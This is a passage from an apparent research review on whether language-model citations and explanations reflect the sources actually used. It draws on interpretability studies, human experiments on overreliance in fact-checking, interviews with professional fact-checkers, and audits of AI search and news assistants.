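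The transfer to HotpotQA was also weak. The model cited exactly the right documents for only about 2% of the 6,808 questions, even after a twentyfold improvement. Some answers failed because of their format, such as "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

### Shallow matching or reading the document

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies on shallow heuristics, especially matching entity names, and that it can happen in parallel with answer generation. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on citation, although they had expected a faithful citation to depend strongly on it. Citing by matching would also be consistent with how citations moved in the planting experiments.

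The experiment does not establish that the matching is shallow. Patching detects only what differs between the two runs, as Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise, and here the relevant document contained both the name "Uganda" and the answer, while the irrelevant one contained neither. Finding the right entity is also a sensible first step in reading a document for an answer, so it could be part of either shallow matching or real reading. A better test would add a document such as "Uganda borders Kenya", which matches the name but does not answer the question. If the model cited it as readily as the relevant document, that would be much stronger evidence of shallow matching.

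Some of the study's results suggest that citing and answering overlap. Van Dort and Heuss describe a correct answer token as necessary but not sufficient for a citation. Strengthening the citation components also raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 0.55 to 0.64, which would be surprising if those components affected only citations. Van Dort and Heuss did not map the components that produce the answer, so they could not measure the overlap. The hypothesis that citing and answering are parallel processes is plausible and would explain unfaithful citations, but the study did not test whether any particular citation was faithful.

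Patching also located individual components but did not establish the routes between them. Path patching is more specific. It changes the input to one later component at a time and could show whether the entity match reaches the citation directly or through the answer. A weak effect can be misleading too, because other components sometimes compensate when researchers disrupt one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a copied activation may not fit its new context and may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. It recommends combining patching with other interventions, unrelated patches as controls, and new kinds of prompts. Van Dort and Heuss did some of this with their amplification tests and HotpotQA, but all their results come from one small model.

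### Retrieved and parametric knowledge across layers

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied answers instead of citations. They used five open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and gave each a passage containing either the correct answer or a false replacement. By measuring how much attention passed between parts of the input, they divided the process into four overlapping stages:

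1. The model connects the possible answer with the rest of the passage.
2. Information about that answer reaches the tokens of the question.
3. The information reaches the position where the model will write its answer.
4. In the deepest layers, retrieved and parametric knowledge compete.

The model seems to compute a passage's relevance in the second stage. When Wang and colleagues blocked attention between the possible answer and the question then, the output changed most for relevant passages. This agrees with the patching result for "Uganda", where the question's tokens also carried information about the document. Attention alone is weaker evidence, because a component can attend to a word without that word changing the output.

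The team therefore also switched off neurons (the individual units inside MLPs) that were active mainly with a passage or mainly without one. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, averaged over three datasets. The noisy passages were randomly chosen search results.

| Neurons switched off | Passage with the answer | Noisy passage |
|---|---|---|
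| None | 55.96 | 16.75 |
| Linked to parametric knowledge | 49.39 | 13.31 |
| Linked to retrieved knowledge | 43.32 | 18.05 |

Wang and colleagues found that switching off the neurons linked to retrieved knowledge did more harm when the passage was good and slightly helped when it was noisy. This is the expected pattern, but the neurons for retrieved and parametric knowledge are far from cleanly separated. Switching off only those linked to parametric knowledge still lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the passage contained the answer. The team reports no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, so some of the loss may come from general damage to the model. *Attributing Response to Context* includes such a control for attention heads. Disabling the ten heads its method selected generally changed the response more than disabling ten random ones.

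Both studies link MLPs in the later layers to parametric knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that MLPs contributed less to the passage's answer when that answer was false, while attention's contribution hardly changed. The MLPs may be comparing the passage with the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied citations in long reports based on up to 15 documents. They found that MLPs in Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters made larger changes at correct citations than at incorrect ones. Strong MLP activity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is ignoring its sources. Dassen and colleagues suggest that parametric knowledge helps to confirm what the document says.

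The labels record only whether the cited document supports the statement. A post-rationalized citation would count as correct, and one might expect strong parametric activity in such cases. The detector was limited even at finding incorrect citations. Its best score for separating them from correct ones was 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the larger model, it found 69% of the incorrect citations, but about two-thirds of its warnings were false alarms.

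### Highlights as evidence of the source

Few readers could use a list of attention heads, so it is more practical to present such measurements as highlights, which mark the most important words in the evidence. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested whether highlights reveal which source a model used.

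To know the true source of each answer, the researchers first asked each model the question without any passage, then kept only passages that gave a different answer. In one example, the model recalls that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, while one passage places it in Ankara and another in Calgary. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the first passage. The researchers could therefore compare each highlight with a known source, whereas the usual tests remove the highlighted words and check whether the output changes.

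A study tested four methods on five models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. One measure was how much the five highest word scores reduced uncertainty about which source the model had used. When the model received one conflicting passage, the possible sources were that passage and the model's parametric knowledge. When it received two passages, the possible sources were the two passages.

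| Method | Words it highlights | One conflicting passage | Two passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | Those that receive attention from the head that most favours the model's answer over its rival | 16.5% | 24.9% |
| Feature ablation | Those whose removal most lowers the answer's logit | 19.8% | 17.9% |
| Integrated gradients | Those to which the answer's logit is most sensitive | about 9% | Lower than the methods above |
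| Attention | Those that receive attention from an influential head in the last layer | about 9% | Lower than the methods above |

MechLight, which the team developed, did best overall. Feature ablation came next, but its results varied widely between models and datasets. Even in the best result, about three-quarters of the uncertainty remained.

On a different test, integrated gradients ranked the answer word almost as highly as MechLight did when the model had taken its answer from a passage. But its scores gave little indication of whether the model had used the passage at all. A highlight on the right word can therefore look convincing without showing where the answer came from.

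All the methods became less accurate with longer passages. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the one closer to the question, while MechLight and attention favoured the earlier one. In some failures, the highlights fell on words such as "The", on names near the answer, or on the question itself. These results are discouraging for fact-checking, where an evidence packet can hold eight passages.

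MechLight also needs both the model's answer and a rival answer to choose an attention head, and a fact-checker would often have no rival answer. If the passages and the model's parametric knowledge both lead to "supported", there is no rival. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to establish the true source in such cases. These are also the cases where post-rationalization is hardest to detect.

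### Knowing a fact and using a passage

A simpler measurement compares the probability the model gives a word with and without the retrieved passages. Abbas and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on their edited passages, and this comparison worked best when they applied it to the exact word in dispute, such as a date. Its average separation score across six models was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Applying it to the whole sentence lowered the average to between 0.67 and 0.70.

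Most of this signal came from the probability the model assigned before it received any passages. A model that already gave a date high probability was more likely to keep it after the edit. The measurement therefore mainly reflects what the model had already learned, and its answer can still come from the passage even when it had learned the fact before. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method is not accurate enough to flag individual citations.

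In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest model tested (14 billion parameters) reported the passage's value, gave the value it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. The other five models did this only six times in total. Such an objection gives the reader two values to check, but when the model doesn't object, the reader still can't tell whether the answer came from the passage or from the model's memory.

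## Experiments with people who check a model's verdicts

A reader who sees a model's evidence may notice that the verdict is wrong, even if nobody can tell whether the model used that evidence. But a convincing explanation may make people rely too much on the model. Researchers have tested both possibilities by giving people a mix of right and wrong verdicts.

### Passages compared with explanations

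Si, Goyal and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and each claim needed at least two sentences of evidence.

For each claim, a search retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs. These contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read the paragraphs and wrote a verdict with a short explanation. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims. For one group of participants, ChatGPT wrote two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's single explanation had the right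 verdict.

| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all claims, people with explanations were right 74% of the time and people with passages 73%, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. People with explanations took about 1 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for people with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people followed it about two-thirds of the time and did worse than those who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious.

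Which kind of help is better on average depends on how often the model is right. If p is that share and readers behave as they did here, the two accuracies are:

- explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)
- passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

These are equal when p is about 0.70. With a more accurate model, explanations would lead to more correct decisions overall, but readers would still miss most of the remaining errors.

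People who saw only the passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so they could not defer to it, an advantage that has little to do with the passages' content. When Si and colleagues showed the passages and the explanation together, accuracy when the explanation was wrong was 43%, between the results for each alone. The improvement over the explanation alone could be due to chance (p = 0.15), although the paper's introduction calls it significant. This group also took the longest, 2.7 minutes per claim.

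Two-sided explanations reduced overreliance, but they lowered accuracy by 14 points on claims where the single explanation was right. Participants had to choose between two fluent arguments, and in 41.8% of their comments they said they had picked the more convincing one. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. One explanation ranked him third and the other fifth, and both cited Wikipedia.

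When participants rejected a wrong explanation without seeing the passages, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then confirmed both facts. In the Labor Day case, the judge's reasoning similarly contradicted its verdict. Readers can catch this kind of error without any evidence, but they can't spot a wrong explanation this way if it is consistent.

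The groups were small and 22% of the verdicts were wrong, so each figure in the last column comes from only about 70 judgements. The claims were also deliberately misleading, so people may do better on ordinary ones.

### Sources as links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links to sources, which are more common in commercial systems than full passages. They asked 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Every participant saw answers with an explanation, with three web links, with both and with neither.

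| Theta's answer came with | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Opened a source (right / wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | – |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | – |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 28.2% / 27.9% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.0% / 22.1% |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, which is what a fact-checker needs. But people still followed 68% of the wrong answers when they saw sources without an explanation.

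Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. More careful participants may have been more likely to open sources, so opening one may not have caused the whole difference. Without links, the figure was 19.5%, so the presence of links alone may have made some people think harder.

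Here too, people followed wrong explanations less often when the explanations contradicted themselves. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations did so, and people followed them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. One of the three answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

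The links in this experiment were real and mostly led to accurate pages, but invalid or irrelevant ones can also make an answer look more credible. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested 4,927 US participants and found that reference links raised trust in AI search results whether or not the links were valid. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had taken them at random from other people's questions, though relevant citations raised it more. Both studies measured trust with rating scales, so they don't show how many wrong answers people would have acted on.

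### A whole document, three passages or an explanation

A reader with a source open still has to find the relevant part. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this with 162 US crowdworkers, who checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. One article reported that putting out food for predators had cut raids on capercaillie nests from 53% to 22%. In the wrong version of this finding, breeding success had risen by 35%.

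Each participant judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. One group had the full article, another group had the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for the answer, and a third group had a language model's explanation. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Support | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
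|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 84% | about 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 98% | about 60% |

The three groups showed no statistically clear difference in overall accuracy, but they made different kinds of errors. People given explanations accepted nearly all the answers, including most of the wrong ones. People given passages accepted the fewest wrong answers but rejected more right ones, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm them. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, so the people given explanations were apparently unaware that they were missing more errors.

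For short answers, such as the location of a study, the type of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For answers that combined several facts, people given the full article were more accurate than people given explanations, and perhaps more accurate than people given passages. This is a problem for fact-checkers that present short extracts, because a claim that depends on several facts is most likely to need text that the extracts leave out.

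The instructions probably increased overreliance on the explanations. Participants read that "a different AI will check the answer", but Irons and colleagues had told that model to justify the answer it received. The model sometimes objected anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. In the other cases, participants read a one-sided defence that they had reason to take for an independent check. A model that really checked the answers might have misled people less. The result is still relevant to systems such as RAFTS, which choose a verdict before writing the explanation.

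The researchers also discarded articles for which a participant had opened too little of the supporting information, so their results describe people who looked at it and don't show how many people would.

### Explaining why a model is uncertain

A system could warn readers about doubtful verdicts by displaying its confidence, but people interpret the figure differently. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer.

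The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer each. Some of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale, people rated right answers only 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones. High-confidence indicators raised ratings by the same amount compared with low-confidence ones, so a misplaced indicator could cancel out the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers.

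Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, tried to make uncertainty easier to act on by pointing to its causes in the evidence. Their method, called CLUE, takes a claim with two or three passages and has three steps:

1. It calculates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities p that the model gives to "supported", "refuted" and "neutral". The formula is u = −Σ p log p. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64, and three equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.10.
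2. It takes the attention head in the last layer that matters most to the verdict and looks for phrases that this head connects, either between the claim and a passage or between two passages. GPT-4o labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. It puts the three most important pairs into a prompt, and the model writes a verdict and explains how these agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. In a second version, CLUE also steers the model's attention towards the chosen phrases as it writes.

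To test whether the explanations were faithful, Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the input. A faithful explanation should mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation between mentioning a word and its effect on uncertainty was slightly negative in every test. With CLUE, the correlation was positive but still weak, never rising much above 0.10.

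Twelve people then ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each version of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality. These figures appear to combine the two versions, because CLUE's share and the ordinary prompt's add up to about 100%. CLUE supplied two of the three explanations, so it would come first 67% of the time by chance. Its lead over chance was therefore modest for helpfulness and almost absent for overall quality. The raters often disagreed with each other.

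The raters slightly preferred the version without steering, although the steered version was more faithful on the automatic test. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering made the text less natural because the model kept to the chosen phrases even when they were fragments. The raters did not have to accept or reject any verdicts, so their rankings are evidence of plausibility rather than utility.

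### Evidence on the same page

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested CLUE's explanations in a decision-making task. They showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims each from DRUID, the dataset of real claims and retrieved passages. Each claim came with a verdict from a 14-billion-parameter model, a certainty percentage and two boxes that opened to show the evidence. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research".

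One group of participants saw CLUE explanations of the model's uncertainty, another saw explanations of the verdict, and the third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 | 69 | 69 | 208 |
| Used right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
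| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% | 64% |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The type of explanation had no statistically clear effect on this, but the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so the seven-point difference between the two explanation groups on wrong verdicts could be real or due to chance. Certainty had a clearer effect, as people used 62.6% of verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of the others.

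64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and three never opened any. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more often than the explanation (51.8%), the AI's verdict (41.1%) or its certainty (31.0%).

People who received an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, but they were not clearly more likely to accept a wrong verdict. This may be because the explanations quoted or summarised the passages and so told readers enough to judge the verdicts. It may also be because reading the second passage seldom changed anyone's decision.

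The experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped because every group could open it, although Warren and colleagues conclude that access to it enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully. Choosing "do more research" on a wrong verdict is also weaker evidence that someone found the mistake than rejecting the verdict would be, because the person may only have been unsure. People made the same choice for 27% of the right verdicts. The experiment included only four wrong verdicts, so one unusually obvious or well-hidden error could noticeably change the result.

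Across all participants, those who trusted the system more also used its verdicts more (a correlation of 0.43). But the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups, which is hard to explain because the groups used the verdicts at similar rates.

One CLUE explanation shows why some participants called the explanations contradictory. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model correctly judged it false, with 31% certainty. One passage began, "No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate'" that energy. According to the explanation, the model became more certain of its verdict because the passage contradicted the claim, but less certain because the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" agreed with it. Those words agree with the claim only if the reader ignores the opening "No". If they did make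 the model less certain, the explanation was faithful and exposed the model's misreading. But a participant could easily have taken it as a sign that the evidence was divided.

### How often people open sources

The 64% in this experiment is far higher than in other studies, although they count different things.

| Study | How people reached a source | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Following a link beside an AI summary in Google | About 1% of visits to pages with a summary |
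| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation number to see the address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues | Following a link to an outside page | 22–28% of answers with sources |
| Warren and colleagues | Opening a box on the same page | 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim |

The lowest figure comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed everyday browsing by 900 US adults during March 2025. People rarely opened the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. They also followed ordinary search results on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% on pages without one. The study did not control who saw a summary, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Many of the searches will also have been for things nobody needed to verify.

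Many people in the experiment by Warren and colleagues opened the evidence, probably partly because they could read it beside the verdict without leaving the page or searching through a website. In the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, chatbot users likewise asked for excerpts showing which part of a source the answer came from, and said they might not follow a link when in a hurry.

Besides access, being observed may also make people more careful. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These people had to follow links to reach sources, yet they opened them 63.8% of the time, a rate almost as high as the one for evidence on the same page. Participants in any experiment also know that somebody will look at their answers, which people searching at home do not expect.

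### Source names, time limits and the question people answer

Warren and colleagues removed source names so that participants' opinions of publishers would not affect the results, and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Several participants complained that they could not fully trust anonymous text. Some tried to guess the source from the text's format or took statistics as a sign of quality. Professional fact-checkers also need to know who published something before they can judge how reliable it is.

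Showing the names of sources could change the results in either direction. A reader who sees that a passage comes from a satirical site may reject a verdict that the passage appears to support. But a familiar name may also persuade people who never open the source. Kim and colleagues displayed full web addresses, including one for the CIA's *World Factbook*, and some participants said that having sources at all made Theta's answers more credible. So if people often open evidence when the names are hidden, that doesn't show they would read as much with the names visible.

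Time pressure probably explains less. Warren and colleagues gave participants five minutes per claim, after which the evidence disappeared. Si and colleagues set no limit, and their participants took about two and a half minutes to read ten paragraphs and decide. Most people could therefore have read two passages well within five minutes, though a limit may still have made them hurry.

The question participants had to answer may matter more. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether the claim was true. The participants read the evidence, decided for themselves and largely ignored the AI. To draw attention back to the AI, the researchers added the time limit and asked participants instead whether they would use its verdict. Si and colleagues asked whether the claim was true, which people can answer without considering the AI. Irons and colleagues asked whether an AI's answer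 matched one article, so their participants never had to decide whether the article itself was right.

These differences help to explain why explanations increased overreliance in three of the experiments but not clearly in the fourth. In the fourth, everyone could see the AI's verdict and open the evidence, so an explanation added comparatively little. Its explanations also quoted or summarised particular passages, which makes them easier to check than a free-form argument for one side. Showing evidence beside an explanation still does not reliably prevent overreliance. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had both were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. However, they had ten paragraphs to search, while participants in the later experiment had two passages.

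All four experiments used paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, who had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer. Irons and colleagues expect that professionals with a stake in the result and more knowledge of the material would be less likely to accept an explanation without checking it, but they did not test this.

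## Fact-checkers' needs and systems in public use

Professional fact-checkers have more reason than paid participants to check the evidence behind an explanation, because they have to defend their verdicts in public. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten of them in June and July 2024. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance investigative journalists. They came from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas and had between two and twelve years' experience. Ten interviews are too few to show how common a need is, and the participants were describing the tools of 2024. But they explained in detail how they work, so their needs can be compared with what a retrieval trace contains.

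### How professionals check a claim

The fact-checkers looked first for primary sources, such as court records, official data or the person who made the claim. One avoided citing news articles because the media add their own interpretation. Another checked what methods a report used, whether it covered the right period, and whether anyone had criticised it. They also compared sources, whereas many automated systems assess each document separately. Those systems also tend to use the secondary sources that fact-checkers distrust, including Wikipedia, news articles and earlier fact-checks.

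When the documents didn't settle a claim, the fact-checkers asked other people. One contacted environmental experts to find out whether a number was realistic. If no document identified the country Alder is in, a fact-checker could call the town hall, but a retrieval system can only search existing documents.

Several fact-checkers found it hard to say how they finally chose a verdict, and some mentioned instinct. Their organisations make up for this with review. At one in Poland, the whole team has to agree before it publishes an article. An American journalist recalled repeating a fact-check about seven times as her story went through new drafts.

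The published article then lets readers repeat the check by listing which website to open, what to search for and which page to read. Some fact-checkers avoided paid tools so that readers could use the same tools. However, the article doesn't record everything the fact-checkers did. One said that research "can be chaotic", but the article presents it as a clear series of steps. A human explanation can therefore also differ from the process that led to the verdict. For these fact-checkers, the evidence and argument must hold up when someone else goes through them.

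The fact-checkers disagreed about how to handle claims they could neither confirm nor refute. Three had sometimes dropped such claims for lack of information. Others thought it was worth publishing what they had found, because it is useful for readers to know when no good data supports a popular belief.

### What a retrieval trace gives them

Nine of the ten fact-checkers wanted tools that explain their own process, and eight talked about explaining uncertainty. The table compares their requests with what a good retrieval trace contains.

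| What fact-checkers want to know | What the trace can supply | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources the tool checked | Retrieved items and the evidence packet | Pages it could not open |
| How it searched | Queries and rankings | The limits of the collection it searched |
| Why it trusted a source | Relevance scores | Who produced the source, how, and how reliable it is |
| Which part of a source matters | Cited passages | The reasoning from the passages to the verdict |
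| Why it is uncertain | Sometimes a confidence score | The weakness in the evidence behind the score |
| What it could not find | Failed queries, if the system saves them | A clear statement of the gap |
| Who built and trained it | Nothing | Training data, languages and funding |

The omission in the third row is the most serious. A high rank means a passage resembles the claim, and a satirical article can resemble it as closely as a court record. The trace would need a separate assessment of each source, including whether it is primary and how its authors know what they report.

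Missing evidence is also hard to report well. If the system searches for the country Alder is in and finds nothing, the page may not exist, the search may have missed it, or a login screen may have blocked it. A fact-checker would respond differently in each case, so the tool should report where it searched and what it didn't find. The adaptive gate tested by Pavlíček and colleagues comes close to doing this, because the model has to name the missing information before searching again, but readers see that record only if the developers display it.

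A confidence percentage without an explanation made one Polish fact-checker more sceptical. He wanted a reason with it, for example that the tool was only 70% sure because a key report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. CLUE, which explains uncertainty through agreements and conflicts between passages, can show that two passages disagree but not that one of them has an unreliable author.

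Replication also means something different for a model. A reader who retraces a journalist's steps can judge whether the conclusion follows. Running a model again may produce a different verdict from the same evidence, as happened with 20 of 293 claims in the audit by Pavlíček and colleagues. A replicable explanation therefore has to include an argument that a person can check without the model.

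Only three of the ten raised the question of faithfulness. Some would accept a clear explanation even if it didn't match how the tool actually worked, because they could pass the clues on to their readers. But an American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". A search log recorded by the software avoids that particular risk, unlike a model's own account of how it searched.

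### Audits of AI search and news assistants

The public mostly uses general assistants that search the web, and these show much less than a full trace. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight of them in February 2025. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes the test. They chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each assistant an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 1,600 queries in all. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among the first three results.

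The products answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more queries correctly than the free ones, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often.

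This test measured finding a known article, so the 60% does not mean that most citations in ordinary answers are wrong. Some publishers had also blocked the companies' web crawlers, and in those cases it might have been best to decline to answer. The researchers ran each query once, and repeating it could give different results.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested assistants with more natural questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one significant problem.

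| Assistant (free version, May–June 2025) | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing was the most common fault, affecting about 69% of the answers that had any significant problem. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of all answers. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing total, as the other three assistants had sourcing problems in an average of about 18% of their answers. Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page in 42% of cases. In 54%, its sourcing claims were wrong or impossible to check, such as statements attributed to a broadcaster with a link to another site or no link at all.

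Some answers had too many sources. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. Such a list may accurately record what the search returned, but readers will probably take it as support for the answer. An interface should therefore separate the pages the system found from those that support a statement.

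The audit also found mistakes about missing evidence. ChatGPT told the German broadcaster ZDF that it had no information on the World Cup, although it did. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that the broadcaster said he had not made one. Reporting that evidence is missing helps readers only if it is actually missing and the system doesn't treat its absence as evidence against the claim.

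The study's design may have made some results worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, perhaps partly because some journalists were stricter than others.

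Such audits can measure how often an answer's source is missing, is broken or does not support it. If the cited page does not exist or does not contain the statement, the assistant must have got the statement elsewhere, unless the page has changed. But if the page supports the statement, an auditor who sees only the finished answer cannot tell whether the assistant used the page. Perplexity's and Copilot's lower rates of sourcing problems therefore don't show how many of their other citations were faithful.

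The figures also describe products that have since changed. In an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had a significant problem. In the BBC's part of the later study, the share was 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 2025 results in July 2026. It also cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

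Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, found that chatbots presented content from Russian state outlets under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). A citation to such an outlet could be poor evidence even if it leads to a real page that contains the statement. Readers would notice only if they looked at the source, and Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that just one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

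### Asking Grok and Perplexity on X

Users of the social network X can ask for a post to be checked by tagging an AI assistant in a reply. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A September 2026 revision of the study lowered the count to 1,555,275.

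The revision also changes the comparison with professional fact-checkers. In the earlier version, Grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives revised figures of 57.9% for Grok 3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. (Patrick Warren, a co-author, is not the Greta Warren who conducted the interviews.) The revised comparison uses 188 posts rated by three hired fact-checkers, so the 1.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison suggests that Grok 3 agreed with a professional about as often as another professional did. But when professionals disagree this much, agreement with one of them is a weak measure of whether a verdict is right.

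Renault and colleagues also found that reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as studies of professional fact-checks have found. When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, but this did not happen with Perplexity. A product's name can therefore affect how readers respond to a verdict, apart from the evidence given for it.

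Wack and Warren examined what evidence Grok's replies contained. They collected a 10% random sample of requests from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true", and analysed 36,675 of them. They recovered Grok's answer to 30,390, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the answers by the evidence they gave:

| Evidence in Grok's reply (January–February 2026) | Share of answers |
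|---|---|
| A link or a named source | 30.4% |
| Unnamed reports or searches | 59.8% |
| None | 9.8% |

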